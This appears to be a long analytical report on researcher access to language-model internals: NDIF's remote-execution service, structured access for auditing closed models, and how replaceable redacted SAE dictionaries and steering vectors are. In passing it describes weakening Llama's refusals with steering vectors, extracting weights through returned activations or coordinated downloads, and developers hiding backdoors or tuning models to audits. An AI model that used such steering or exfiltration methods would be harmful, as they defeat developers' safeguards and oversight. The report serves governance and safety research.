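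The pilot's survey results were positive, but Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. Users rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. About half of them estimated that eDIF had saved them 10–30% of their time, a third put the saving at 30–50%, and one person put it higher. Those shares fit six respondents exactly, as does the 83.3% who said they had partly integrated the tools into their research. The people who answered were probably the ones who had got the most out of the service.

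The team also tried to run NDIF's software on a university supercomputer in Erlangen with eight AMD GPUs. The model code needed few changes. Scheduling was harder, because users get machines on a shared supercomputer for fixed periods, while a service like NDIF has to keep a model loaded all day. The supercomputer also didn't allow Docker, the packaging system NDIF's server depends on, so the team had to rebuild much of the setup by hand.

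### Keeping users apart

A service that runs strangers' experiments on a shared model has to stop one user from damaging the model for others. Anthropic avoided this problem in Garçon, its internal tool for studying its own models, by giving each researcher a separate copy of the model. Researchers can run any code they like inside the model, so sharing a copy would be unsafe, but running a separate copy for each researcher is expensive even for a company.

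NDIF accepts an intervention graph instead of a program. Each node represents one operation, such as adding two vectors, selecting a token or saving a value. NNsight supports all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on activations, plus some special ones for tasks like computing gradients. These are enough for nearly any interpretability experiment, and limiting users to them leaves much less room to attack the server than running arbitrary Python would.

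Users can still do more than they could with a chatbot service, which accepts only text. An attacker could look for a flaw in one of the operations or in the software that reads the graph. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that their design is safe for shared use, but they don't report any attempts to break it.

Each user's changes last only for that user's run. The server attaches the experiment to the model at the layers the user chose, runs the model once, and detaches the experiment. If one researcher sets a neuron to 10 and another then reads the same neuron, the second gets the model's ordinary value. An experiment that needs the weights receives a copy, so a user can try out an edited weight without changing the original.

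NDIF also relies on Hugging Face to enforce model developers' access rules. Meta, for example, can require people to accept its terms before they download Llama. NNsight has to fetch the model's configuration from Hugging Face before it can build a request, so someone Meta hasn't approved can't get past that step. The paper describes no second check on NDIF's server. The lack of one would matter little for open models, because a person who got around the Hugging Face check would gain remote use of a model that others can already download.

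These measures protect the server and its users from each other's mistakes and, to some extent, from attacks, but they don't limit how much computing time each user gets. Neuronpedia publishes an hourly limit, but NDIF's website and paper give no limit on how many requests a user may send, how long a request may run, or how much data it may return. NDIF may well enforce such limits without announcing them. Heithoff and colleagues plan to introduce quotas per user and reserved time slots as eDIF grows.

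### What the terms forbid, and what NDIF watches

NDIF's *Get Started* tells new users to install NNsight, register for a key and open a practice notebook, but sets out no terms of use. NDIF's other public descriptions don't list forbidden topics, prompts or kinds of experiment. The registration form might set conditions, and NCSA presumably has rules for users of its supercomputers, but NDIF doesn't describe either.

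Monitoring is just as poorly documented. The only published comment on it is in a short ethics statement, where Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that seeing inside a model could help people abuse it, for instance by exploiting its weaknesses. They "strongly urge" responsible use and monitoring of their tools but don't describe any monitoring of their own. NDIF doesn't document whether it stores requests or results, for how long, who can read them, or what would lead it to close an account.

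NDIF could easily inspect requests, because each one arrives as a readable file containing the prompt, the layers it touches and the operations in order. A reviewer could see that a user had added a vector at layer 16, but not what the vector does, since it arrives as thousands of unlabelled numbers. That gap in the documentation also matters to honest users, because a researcher with an unpublished idea sends all of it to NDIF's server in every request.

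NDIF appears to permit harmful steering. Korznikov and colleagues weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B by adding vectors to its activations, which is one of the simplest experiments to write in NNsight. NDIF hosts the same model, and its public documents describe no check on such vectors and no filter on the model's answers.

The output checks that suit a steering service would work poorly for NDIF, because a request may return no text. The Andromeda experiment returns 8,192 numbers, and others return a probability, a gradient or a trained probe. A classifier that reads answers would miss much of what users receive, and when it did block something, it would often be blocking research on refusals.

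The argument for leaving users unsupervised is that NDIF's models are public, so a blocked user could go elsewhere. This is convincing for Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on a single good GPU. It's weaker for Llama 3.1 405B, because NDIF also supplies the hardware. Bau's point that most academics can't run models of that size also applies to most people who might want to misuse one. Hardly anyone has argued that steering a 405B model is dangerous enough to worry about, and NDIF's account system gives some protection anyway, since a university sign-in connects a key to a real person. If open models became much more capable, though, NDIF would have a better reason to log requests to the largest ones and to disclose that it does.

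### The cost of relying on one service

NDIF has made some research easier. According to its home page, more than 110 published papers have used NDIF or the NNsight library. The project's own conference abstract, *NDIF*, mentions studies of how models represent concepts across languages and how they track what other people believe. But NNsight also runs on local machines, so some of the papers counted may not have used NDIF's servers in Illinois.

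A stored intervention graph also makes experiments easier to repeat. Researchers usually write their experiments into the code that runs the model, so a second group has to recreate the whole setup. NDIF keeps the graph separate from the model, so another researcher can run the same graph on the same server or on a different one that holds the same weights.

The service depends on a few institutions. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports a founding award of $9 million from the US National Science Foundation. NDIF names one university team as its developer and one supercomputer, Delta, as its source of computing power. Researchers could lose access mid-project if the grant ended or Delta's managers needed the GPUs for something else. NDIF's team also decides which models stay loaded, and researchers who want to study any other model have to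 wait for someone to deploy it.

Losing NDIF would do less damage than losing Ember did, because NDIF's server code, NNsight and the model weights are all public. Anyone who used Llama 3.1 8B could delete `remote=True` from their code and run it on their own GPU. The Ansbach team's pilot also showed that a university group can set up a second copy of the service with some help from the original developers.

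That fallback becomes less useful as models get larger. The Ansbach machine has 384 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is enough for a 70B model but less than half of what Llama 3.1 405B needs. The AMD machine in Erlangen, with 1.5 terabytes, was big enough, and the team also hosted Meta's Llama 4 Maverick there, but only experimentally. Researchers who use NDIF to study the largest open models would therefore have trouble moving elsewhere at short notice. They would be sensible to keep their own copies of the graphs and results, and to repeat the main experiment on a smaller model that they can run themselves.

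## Could remote execution give researchers the inside of closed models?

NDIF keeps its models' weights on a server, but anyone with enough hardware can download the same weights and run the models themselves. If a developer hosted a closed model this way, researchers would have no other copy, so they could run only experiments that fit within the service's limits.

Bau proposed this use for NDIF in his 2024 memo, as a middle course between open and closed release. A developer can't recall an open model. Bau's example is the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people used to make child sexual abuse material after Stability AI published its parameters. A closed model avoids that problem, but outsiders can't study its internals. Bau imagined a network of hosts, some with technical safeguards against theft of the weights and some serving as neutral parties between a model's developer and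 the people building on it.

### What researchers asked for

Bau's plan is a form of structured access. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, take the term from an earlier paper by Shevlane, who used it to mean a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The controls should prevent harmful use and stop the user from getting around them by modifying or copying the system. An ordinary chatbot API already fits this description. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early case for the idea from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than paying customers. It also suggested that a neutral third party, instead of the developer, could decide which uses to permit.

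To find out how much access researchers need, Bucknall and Trager collected 66 papers on AI safety, starting with those published since 2020 by five companies and research groups and adding papers that cited them. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, 14 studied a model that the researchers' own organisation had built, nine studied open models and two used a mixture. None relied on an API alone, whereas five of the 15 papers on evaluating models did. The sample exaggerates the role of in-house models, because 30 of the papers came from the five organisations. Only one of the 18 academic papers had in-house access, and academic papers used APIs more often.

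They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said that access to models had affected which projects they took on. One described studying how a model keeps track of which words names such as x and y stand for. GPT-4 could do this easily, but the open model GPT-Neo 20B struggled, so it was unclear whether the open model's mechanism was worth studying. Open models have improved so much that the example is now dated, but researchers who want to explain the newest closed models still have the same difficulty.

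The core features that Bucknall and Trager recommended for a "research API" were more information about each model, the scores it uses to choose words, versions that stay available, fine-tuning, and families of related models. These features did not include activations. Simple text access was enough for many evaluations in 2023, and their interviewees disagreed about whether interpretability would ever produce reliable tests. Bucknall and Trager thought that access to internals could become essential if it did.

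### From text to fine-tuning

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make a stronger demand in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They call text-only access "black-box" and full access, including the weights, "white-box". In between is "de facto white-box" access, which lets a user run any process on the model but not copy its parameters. Remote execution would offer this intermediate access to a closed model. The table lists the levels of access between text and full experimental control.

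| What the service allows | What the researcher receives | What a researcher can test |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers to prompts | How the model behaves on the inputs someone thought to try |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to choose each next token | Whether the model nearly gave a different answer, for instance whether it only just refused |
| Activations | The vectors computed at each layer | Whether the model represents something that it doesn't write |
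| Gradients | How much a small change to an input or internal value would change the output | Which parts of the input or activations mattered, and which inputs make the model fail |
| Interventions | The output after a change to the activations | Whether a feature causes a behaviour, as in steering |
| Fine-tuning | The model after further training | Whether harmful abilities return after a little training |

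A developer does not have to grant these kinds of access in order. In 2023, some companies sold fine-tuning through their APIs without exposing activations. Bucknall and Trager also point out that a researcher can switch off part of a model and observe the effect without seeing the values that part held.

Suppose an auditor asks a lending model about a thousand invented applicants and finds no difference between two ethnic groups. The auditor can't tell from the answers whether the model is fair or its developer knew the test and corrected the answers to it. Casper and colleagues list several failures that are similarly hard to detect from outputs, including backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), which ordinary tests rarely set off because testers don't know which input to try. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and training data,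 since some problems are easier to trace through the data than through the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents a more cautious position, that text access is the minimum any audit needs because it shows how the system would actually behave, works whatever the system's design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. On this view, someone asking for deeper access should first explain which question text can't answer.

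The case for giving auditors gradients and fine-tuning access is fairly clear. They let auditors find failures more efficiently, and ordinary answers can't reveal a harmful ability that appears only after further training. Access to activations is harder to justify, because an auditor has to interpret them correctly. An auditor who relied on feature labels like those of Goodfire's deception features could draw the wrong conclusion from real activations.

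### What the returned numbers give away

A model computes each layer's activations by applying its weights to the previous layer's activations, so every activation vector a service returns gives a little evidence about the weights. Gradients also give evidence about them, and a full set of weight gradients is as large as the model, with one number per weight. A service that returned activations and gradients without limit would gradually give away part of what it was protecting.

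A service can leak some information about a model's weights even when it keeps them on its own servers and returns no activations. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) reported that outsiders could recover part of a commercial model through its API, though not enough to run the model.

It is less clear how much each further kind of access adds to the risk. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the effect of different forms of access on model theft as an unanswered research question. A developer deciding how many activations to return would have no agreed figure to work from.

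Developers also have secrets much smaller than the weights. A researcher who receives a single activation vector learns its length, a clue to the model's size that OpenAI kept private when it withheld its GPT-4 dictionary. The number of layers a researcher can choose from is another clue to its size. A limit on data volume could make copying the weights impractical, but the first request could still reveal both clues.

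### Limiting what comes back

The simplest protection is for the service to return results but not activations. Bucknall and Trager note that someone training a probe may not need to see the activations it learns from. If each activation has 8,192 numbers, a linear probe has about as many weights, so returning the probe sends back about as much data as one activation. The service could instead return only the probe's accuracy, which is a single number, but then the researcher can't inspect the cases the probe got wrong or apply it to new text outside the service.

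Exploratory work loses more under remote execution. A researcher could train a sparse autoencoder on the server without seeing the activations, but its decoder vectors would also reveal directions in the model's activation space and the length of its activation vectors. The developer might therefore withhold the decoder vectors too, which would prevent other researchers from checking the features reported in the paper.

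A service that lets people write their own experiments also can't rely on blocking specific activations by name, because users who choose what to save can save those activations anyway. It needs to limit the total data it returns. Bau's memo sketches this approach for very large closed models, arguing that researchers can do the full range of legitimate work with very small downloads. A thief would then need the combined bandwidth of all the service's users for many months, and an attentive operator would notice.

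A model with a trillion parameters occupies two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If each user could download one gigabyte a day, one person would need 2,000 days to download that much, but 100 people working together would need 20. The operator would therefore have to monitor total downloads across accounts as well as each user's. These figures describe only the volume of data, and recovering a useful part of the model could take much less data.

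The same budget would also restrict honest research. If a model's activation vectors were as long as Llama 3.1 70B's, one gigabyte would hold one layer's activations for about 61,000 tokens. Templeton and colleagues used ten million tokens to check for dead features. Downloading the activations for that many tokens would take more than five months, so the analysis would have to run on the server.

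Developers can also restrict who gets access. *Beyond Release* (2025) describes how hard it is to identify the right users, and warns that choosing people from a few priority fields could exclude unforeseen contributions. Vetting helps students and independent researchers least, because they have no institution to vouch for them. It also gives the developer influence over who studies its model.

A stricter option is to bring researchers to the model. Casper and colleagues suggest secure research environments as a physical safeguard, alongside technical limits in the API and legal duties like those of auditors in other industries. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends time-limited access and a matrix that matches levels of access to security risks. Researchers on site can use far more data because it never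 leaves the building. But they need permission to travel to the site, work there and publish, and a critic who wants to repeat the experiment needs the same permission.

Google has also tested a system meant to protect the evaluator, by keeping test prompts hidden from the company that runs the model. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts would stop a developer from tuning its model to the test, a problem Casper and colleagues raise, but it doesn't by itself give the evaluator anything beyond text.

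### Who could see activations in late 2026

Most academics could not study the inside of closed models. *After the Award* (2026) lists programmes that help universities use advanced AI, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. Judging by their names, most provide credits, accounts or computing time. These make ordinary use cheaper, but credits for an API that returns only text don't give researchers access to activations.

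Specialist evaluators had more access. The nonprofit METR, which assesses the risks of advanced models, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies gave METR access to internal models and their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Raw chains of thought reveal more than finished answers, but they are still text, not the model's internal computations.

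Government institutes test models before release by agreement with the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes. Such arrangements can lapse. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Whether either institute receives activations from any developer does not appear to be public.

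On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Anthropic's first such arrangement began in October, with METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits.

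The ban on architecture details makes it doubtful that METR can work freely with activations, which would reveal the number of layers and the length of the activation vectors. Anthropic could give METR tools that hide these details, for example by returning features in place of raw vectors, but it hasn't said publicly whether it does. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

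OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff. A checkpoint contains a model's weights, but access to one can be limited to sending it prompts. METR's agreement covers sampling from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, along with training records and monitoring data.

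Only Goodfire's agreement clearly concerns internals. The company will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse models during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, a Chinese news report, describes Goodfire's access as including internal signals from training, which almost certainly means activations. So at least one outside group seems to have the access that Bau had in mind, though it works inside OpenAI. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and it will publish some of them.

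Goodfire is also not a disinterested auditor, because it sells interpretability tools to AI developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in the company in 2025, and IT之家, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had explored buying it for more than $5 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, although he welcomes the extra interpretability research.

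He also argues that the four agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are brief, the evaluators can't use OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Time matters especially for interpretability, because someone has to train the tools or learn to use them before finding anything. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats the time an evaluator has as a separate part of access, on a par with what they can do with the model and what they know about it.

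### The developers' reasons and the replies

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, describes a similar worry at both companies that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The second measure would make it harder for one person to compare how two companies' models work inside.

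Remote access would also cost the developer money. Just holding two terabytes of weights would take at least 15 of the Nvidia H200 GPUs that NDIF uses, and customers could be using that hardware. Engineers would have to build the research interface and keep old versions running, as Bucknall and Trager asked. A company can reasonably weigh these costs against what the research is likely to find, but they are a weaker objection for a developer that already runs such tools for its own interpretability team.

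Casper and colleagues answer the security objection with the safeguards described above. Their answer is good but incomplete, because nobody has shown publicly that such a service would resist a determined thief. Still, a small, monitored group working on site is a much smaller risk than an API open to thousands, so security is a better reason to keep access narrow than to refuse it. *Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety researchers should have the same models as a developer's staff, because the growing labour of AI systems could then also go into safety work outside the companies.

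Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because a safeguard against copying weights doesn't protect a finding that is itself the secret. For example, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study internal data and interview staff, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing, but readers can't check how the conclusions followed from that evidence.

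Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reasoning is plausible for training methods. It would be less convincing for a feature that shows a model recognising a test, but the company making the redaction would usually decide which details are too sensitive to release. Reuters' sources said that overlaps between trade secrets and evidence of risk already lead to disputes.

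From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. MINT describes these as compliance audits, which check whether a company follows its rules. An auditor could do much of that from documents and interviews, so a developer might meet the requirement without giving auditors access to model activations.

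## What is left of each restriction once anyone can download the weights?

When OpenAI withheld its GPT-4 dictionary, outsiders could not recompute it because they did not have the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of Llama, Gemma and Qwen and record the models' activations, from which dictionaries, labels, activating examples and steering vectors are all made. Outsiders can therefore make a substitute for almost anything the developers of these models hold back, though the work ranges from a few lines of code to a large training run.

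### Withheld examples and labels

Activating examples are the easiest part to replace if the developer has released the encoder. Neuronpedia made its own for Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary by running 1.28 million tokens through the model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used about six thousand times as many, 8 billion, to train most of its larger SAEs. A feature that activates on one token in ten million would probably not appear in a sample as small as Neuronpedia's. Finding examples of it would take more text, but still far less than training does.

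Labels also take little compute to replace, and the replacements can be better than the originals. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features of Gemma 2 9B using the tags, such as "baseball", that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They kept the 50 pairs of feature and tag with the best predictions. For most forums, the whole experiment, including steering tests of the labels, took less than 24 hours on a single machine with Nvidia H100 GPUs.

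Both methods need the model, so someone reading about Claude 3 Sonnet's features could not collect new examples for them. Anthropic's choice of what to link therefore did limit what outsiders could see.

### The cost of training a new dictionary

New examples don't help if the developer has deleted the feature itself, as Goodfire did. Anyone who wants to recover it from a dictionary has to find or train a different one.

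Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the best-documented account of the resources needed to train SAEs. They trained SAEs on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity. The project used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes). They say the high cost of training such a set limits research outside industry.

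Replacing a redacted dictionary takes much less, because Goodfire's dictionaries each cover a single layer. Spread evenly over 2,000 SAEs, 20% of GPT-3's computation comes to about one ten-thousandth of GPT-3 for each. A second estimate uses the team's measured speed. An SAE with 131,072 features processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so for 8 billion tokens the training time is

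8,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 1.95 million batches

1.95 million × 0.045 seconds ≈ 24 hours

Goodfire's dictionaries have half as many features, so this part of the work would probably be quicker for them.

The estimate leaves out the high cost of running the model to produce the activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as producing them again. Still, the activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes.

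Other developers have trained SAEs on much less text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set trained at Alibaba on 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. An individual account on Hugging Face offers *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, a single SAE for a small Qwen model. Another developer trained *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which has one SAE for each of the model's 64 layers, for a project on training draft models, which speed up a larger model by guessing its next words.

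| Feature set | Model | Features per SAE | Training tokens per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | 16,384 to about 1 million | 4–16 billion |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | about 16,000 or 65,000 | 5–9 billion |
| *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* | Qwen3.5 4B | 40,960 | 200 million |
| *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* | Qwen3.8 27B | 40,960 | 110 million |

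At four bytes per number, the activations used to train one of the Qwen3.8 SAEs would take up about 2.3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But an SAE trained on so little data may work well on one subject and badly on others. The Qwen3.8 SAEs were trained only on code, and after another 60 million tokens of it, they reconstructed the model's reasoning text worse than before.

Training an SAE also takes less expertise than it once did. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SAEs that the researchers trained from scratch for two small Qwen3 models, using public text and an open-source library called sparsify. They kept the library's default settings and chose only which layers to train on and a few sizes.

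### Dictionaries that already exist

People can often skip training their own SAEs for the most popular open models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, covering four positions in each of its 32 layers at two sizes, about 32,000 and 128,000 features. The Fudan team trained them on public text and published its software for training SAEs and for labelling and displaying their features. The release includes layer 19, which Goodfire's dictionary reads, but it isn't an exact replacement because the Fudan team used the base model (the version before its developer teaches it to act as an assistant) and Goodfire used the chat version.

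The Qwen models have even better SAE coverage. *Qwen-Scope* has SAEs for every layer of seven models, and its developers report that almost all of them have at most a negligible number of dead features. The set from He, Wang and colleagues would add SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3, which *Qwen-Scope* largely leaves out. In June 2026 they promised to publish the weights "in the coming months".

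Llama 3.3 70B has far fewer alternative dictionaries. He, Wang and colleagues compare five large open sets of SAEs, including their own, and none covers a model of that size. Training a new dictionary requires running the 141-gigabyte model. Each activation vector has 8,192 numbers, so storing the vectors from one layer for 8 billion tokens would take about 240 tebibytes at four bytes per number. Goodfire removed a smaller share of this dictionary than of the one for Llama 3.1 8B, but the removed part is considerably harder to replace.

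### Would a new dictionary contain the missing features?

Even someone who trained a dictionary on the same model and chats as Goodfire would get a different one, because training starts from random numbers, and the random seed that determines them affects which features emerge.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this by training SAEs that differed only in the seed. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that made the vectors as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and its cosine similarity to that partner was at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

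Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Training more SAEs increased the proportion of features with a counterpart only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description recognised the feature's texts 87% of the time. Its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. A single training run therefore misses meaningful features that another would have found, whether or not anyone moderates the result. By this measure, changing the seed altered a dictionary far more than Goodfire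 did by removing 3.5% of one.

The 30% figure is probably too low for Goodfire's case. Paulo and Belrose found much more overlap between SAEs that penalise the sum of the feature values than between newer ones that keep a fixed number of features active. Goodfire described the older type in 2024 and may have used it for the dictionaries it released. Smaller dictionaries and longer training also increased the overlap, and earlier researchers had found that small dictionaries for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features.

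A concept can also remain recoverable when its feature has no counterpart in another SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in an independently trained SAE, across many models, layers and dictionary sizes. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But together they covered small regions of activation space that recurred across training seeds, although each SAE divided a region up differently.

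The two-number example shows what this means for a user. Let the removed decoder vector, (0, 1), stand for talking like a pirate. A new SAE might learn (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) in place of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine similarity between (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) is 0.6, so Paulo and Belrose's rule would count the pirate feature as missing. But raising the new feature by 5 and lowering the other by 4 changes the activation by

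5·(0.8, 0.6) − 4·(1, 0) = (4, 3) − (4, 0) = (0, 3)

which moves only the pirate number. The new dictionary covers the concept, but no single entry stands for it, and the user has to work out which entries to combine. That is more work than searching for "pirate" in a list of labels.

Together, the studies suggest that a feature with a strong effect on the model's output would probably reappear in a new dictionary, but one tied to a rare phrase might not. Neither team tested this on features that a developer had removed.

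### Steering without a dictionary

A person who already knows which concept they want may not need an SAE. The simplest alternative is the average difference, which Templeton and colleagues also tried on Claude 3 Sonnet:

w = mean(H⁺) − mean(H⁻)

where H⁺ holds the activations with the concept, H⁻ those without it, and w is the resulting steering vector.

Suppose that three sentences in pirate speech give the activations (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3), and that three plain sentences give (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). The averages are (3, 2) and (3, 0), so

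w = (3, 2) − (3, 0) = (0, 2)

This is twice the decoder vector (0, 1) that the developer removed. The first number varies across sentences in the same way in both groups, so it cancels. Adding w to the activation of a plain sentence, (3, 0), gives (3, 2), and subtracting it from (3, 2) gives (3, 0). The user can again turn pirate speech up or down, without any dictionary.

The method depends on the two groups differing in nothing else. If the first number stood for the sea, and the pirate sentences mentioned ships more often, their average might be (5, 2). The difference would be (2, 2), and steering with it would add more talk of the sea along with the pirate speech. An SAE can sometimes avoid this problem because it learns separate directions from a much wider range of text.

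*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with SAE features and several other methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, taken from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. Generating an example cost less than $0.00006, so each concept's training set cost less than a cent.

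To test steering, the researchers asked the steered models to follow ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. To test detection, the researchers measured each method's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

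| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of extra weights) | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Average difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The average difference steered better than SAE features on average and won on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. It was also a very good detector. But neither method steered well, and telling the model what to write worked much better than either. The last two rows suggest that bad labels explained most of the SAEs' poor detection, because choosing features with examples fixed it. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

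Jørgensen and Hansen revised part of this result in May 2026. Using the features they had labelled with Stack Exchange tags, they steered Gemma 2 9B nearly as well as Wu and colleagues' LoRA baseline for several forums, and much better than the SAEs in *AxBench*. Prompting still worked better than their steering. When they instead used 100 randomly chosen features and their Neuronpedia labels, steering was about as weak as *AxBench* had reported, so the gain seems to come from choosing and labelling features well.

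Their comparison favours the SAEs somewhat. They kept only the best matches between features and tags, and screened out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. They also took the LoRA score from Wu and colleagues, who had measured it on different concepts. Prompting improved too, probably because "baseball" is an easier instruction than a typical automatic label. The study shows how well good SAE features can steer, but is weaker evidence about an average one.

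Redacting a well-labelled feature therefore takes away more than *AxBench* implied. Templeton and colleagues' tests support this, since the SAE feature usually steered better than an average difference made from a handful of texts. But the user can still use LoRA or ReFT-r1, which need the model's weights and some examples but no dictionary. Both steered much better than SAE features in *AxBench*. For a harmless behaviour like pirate speech, asking the model for it works better still.

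Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that steering open models could bring out dangerous capabilities, but they consider the risk added by their method insignificant compared with that of ordinary fine-tuning. They don't test this, but it is a reasonable view of methods that start from an open model.

An SAE remains useful when the user doesn't know what to look for, because its dictionary offers a list of candidates. Computing an average difference requires a concept and examples of it. The two approaches can also be combined by comparing texts with and without a property to find SAE features to steer with. In *Qwen-Scope*, activating a feature for classical Chinese made a Qwen3 model continue a modern story in a literary style.

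### Explorers, steering services and servers

Moderating an explorer hides pages but doesn't change the dictionary. Anyone with the dictionary and the model can regenerate the pages using a private copy of Neuronpedia or the software released alongside *Llama Scope*. Hiding pages works better when the operator has never released the dictionary, as with OpenAI's GPT-4 features.

Restricting steering to an API offers even less protection for an open model, because the operator's controls apply only on its own servers. People who had downloaded Goodfire's SAEs could keep steering after it closed Ember.

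An API for an open model mainly provides hardware. At two bytes per number, Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 gigabytes of GPU memory, which some gaming PCs have. Llama 3.3 70B needs 141 gigabytes, too much for one of NDIF's large H200 GPUs to hold with enough memory left for computation. Services that charge for steering or limit its use therefore restrict users of the larger model much more than users of the smaller one.

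Llama 3.1 405B would need six H200 GPUs at two bytes per weight, or three at one byte, and most people don't have that hardware. Remote execution on NDIF's server limits who can experiment on the model, but only as long as such hardware stays scarce or expensive.

### What the restrictions can still achieve

Restrictions on artifacts for open models could be worth keeping even if they don't stop a determined expert. They might put off casual users, spare people from reading things they don't want to, or keep a company from producing harmful text on its own machines.

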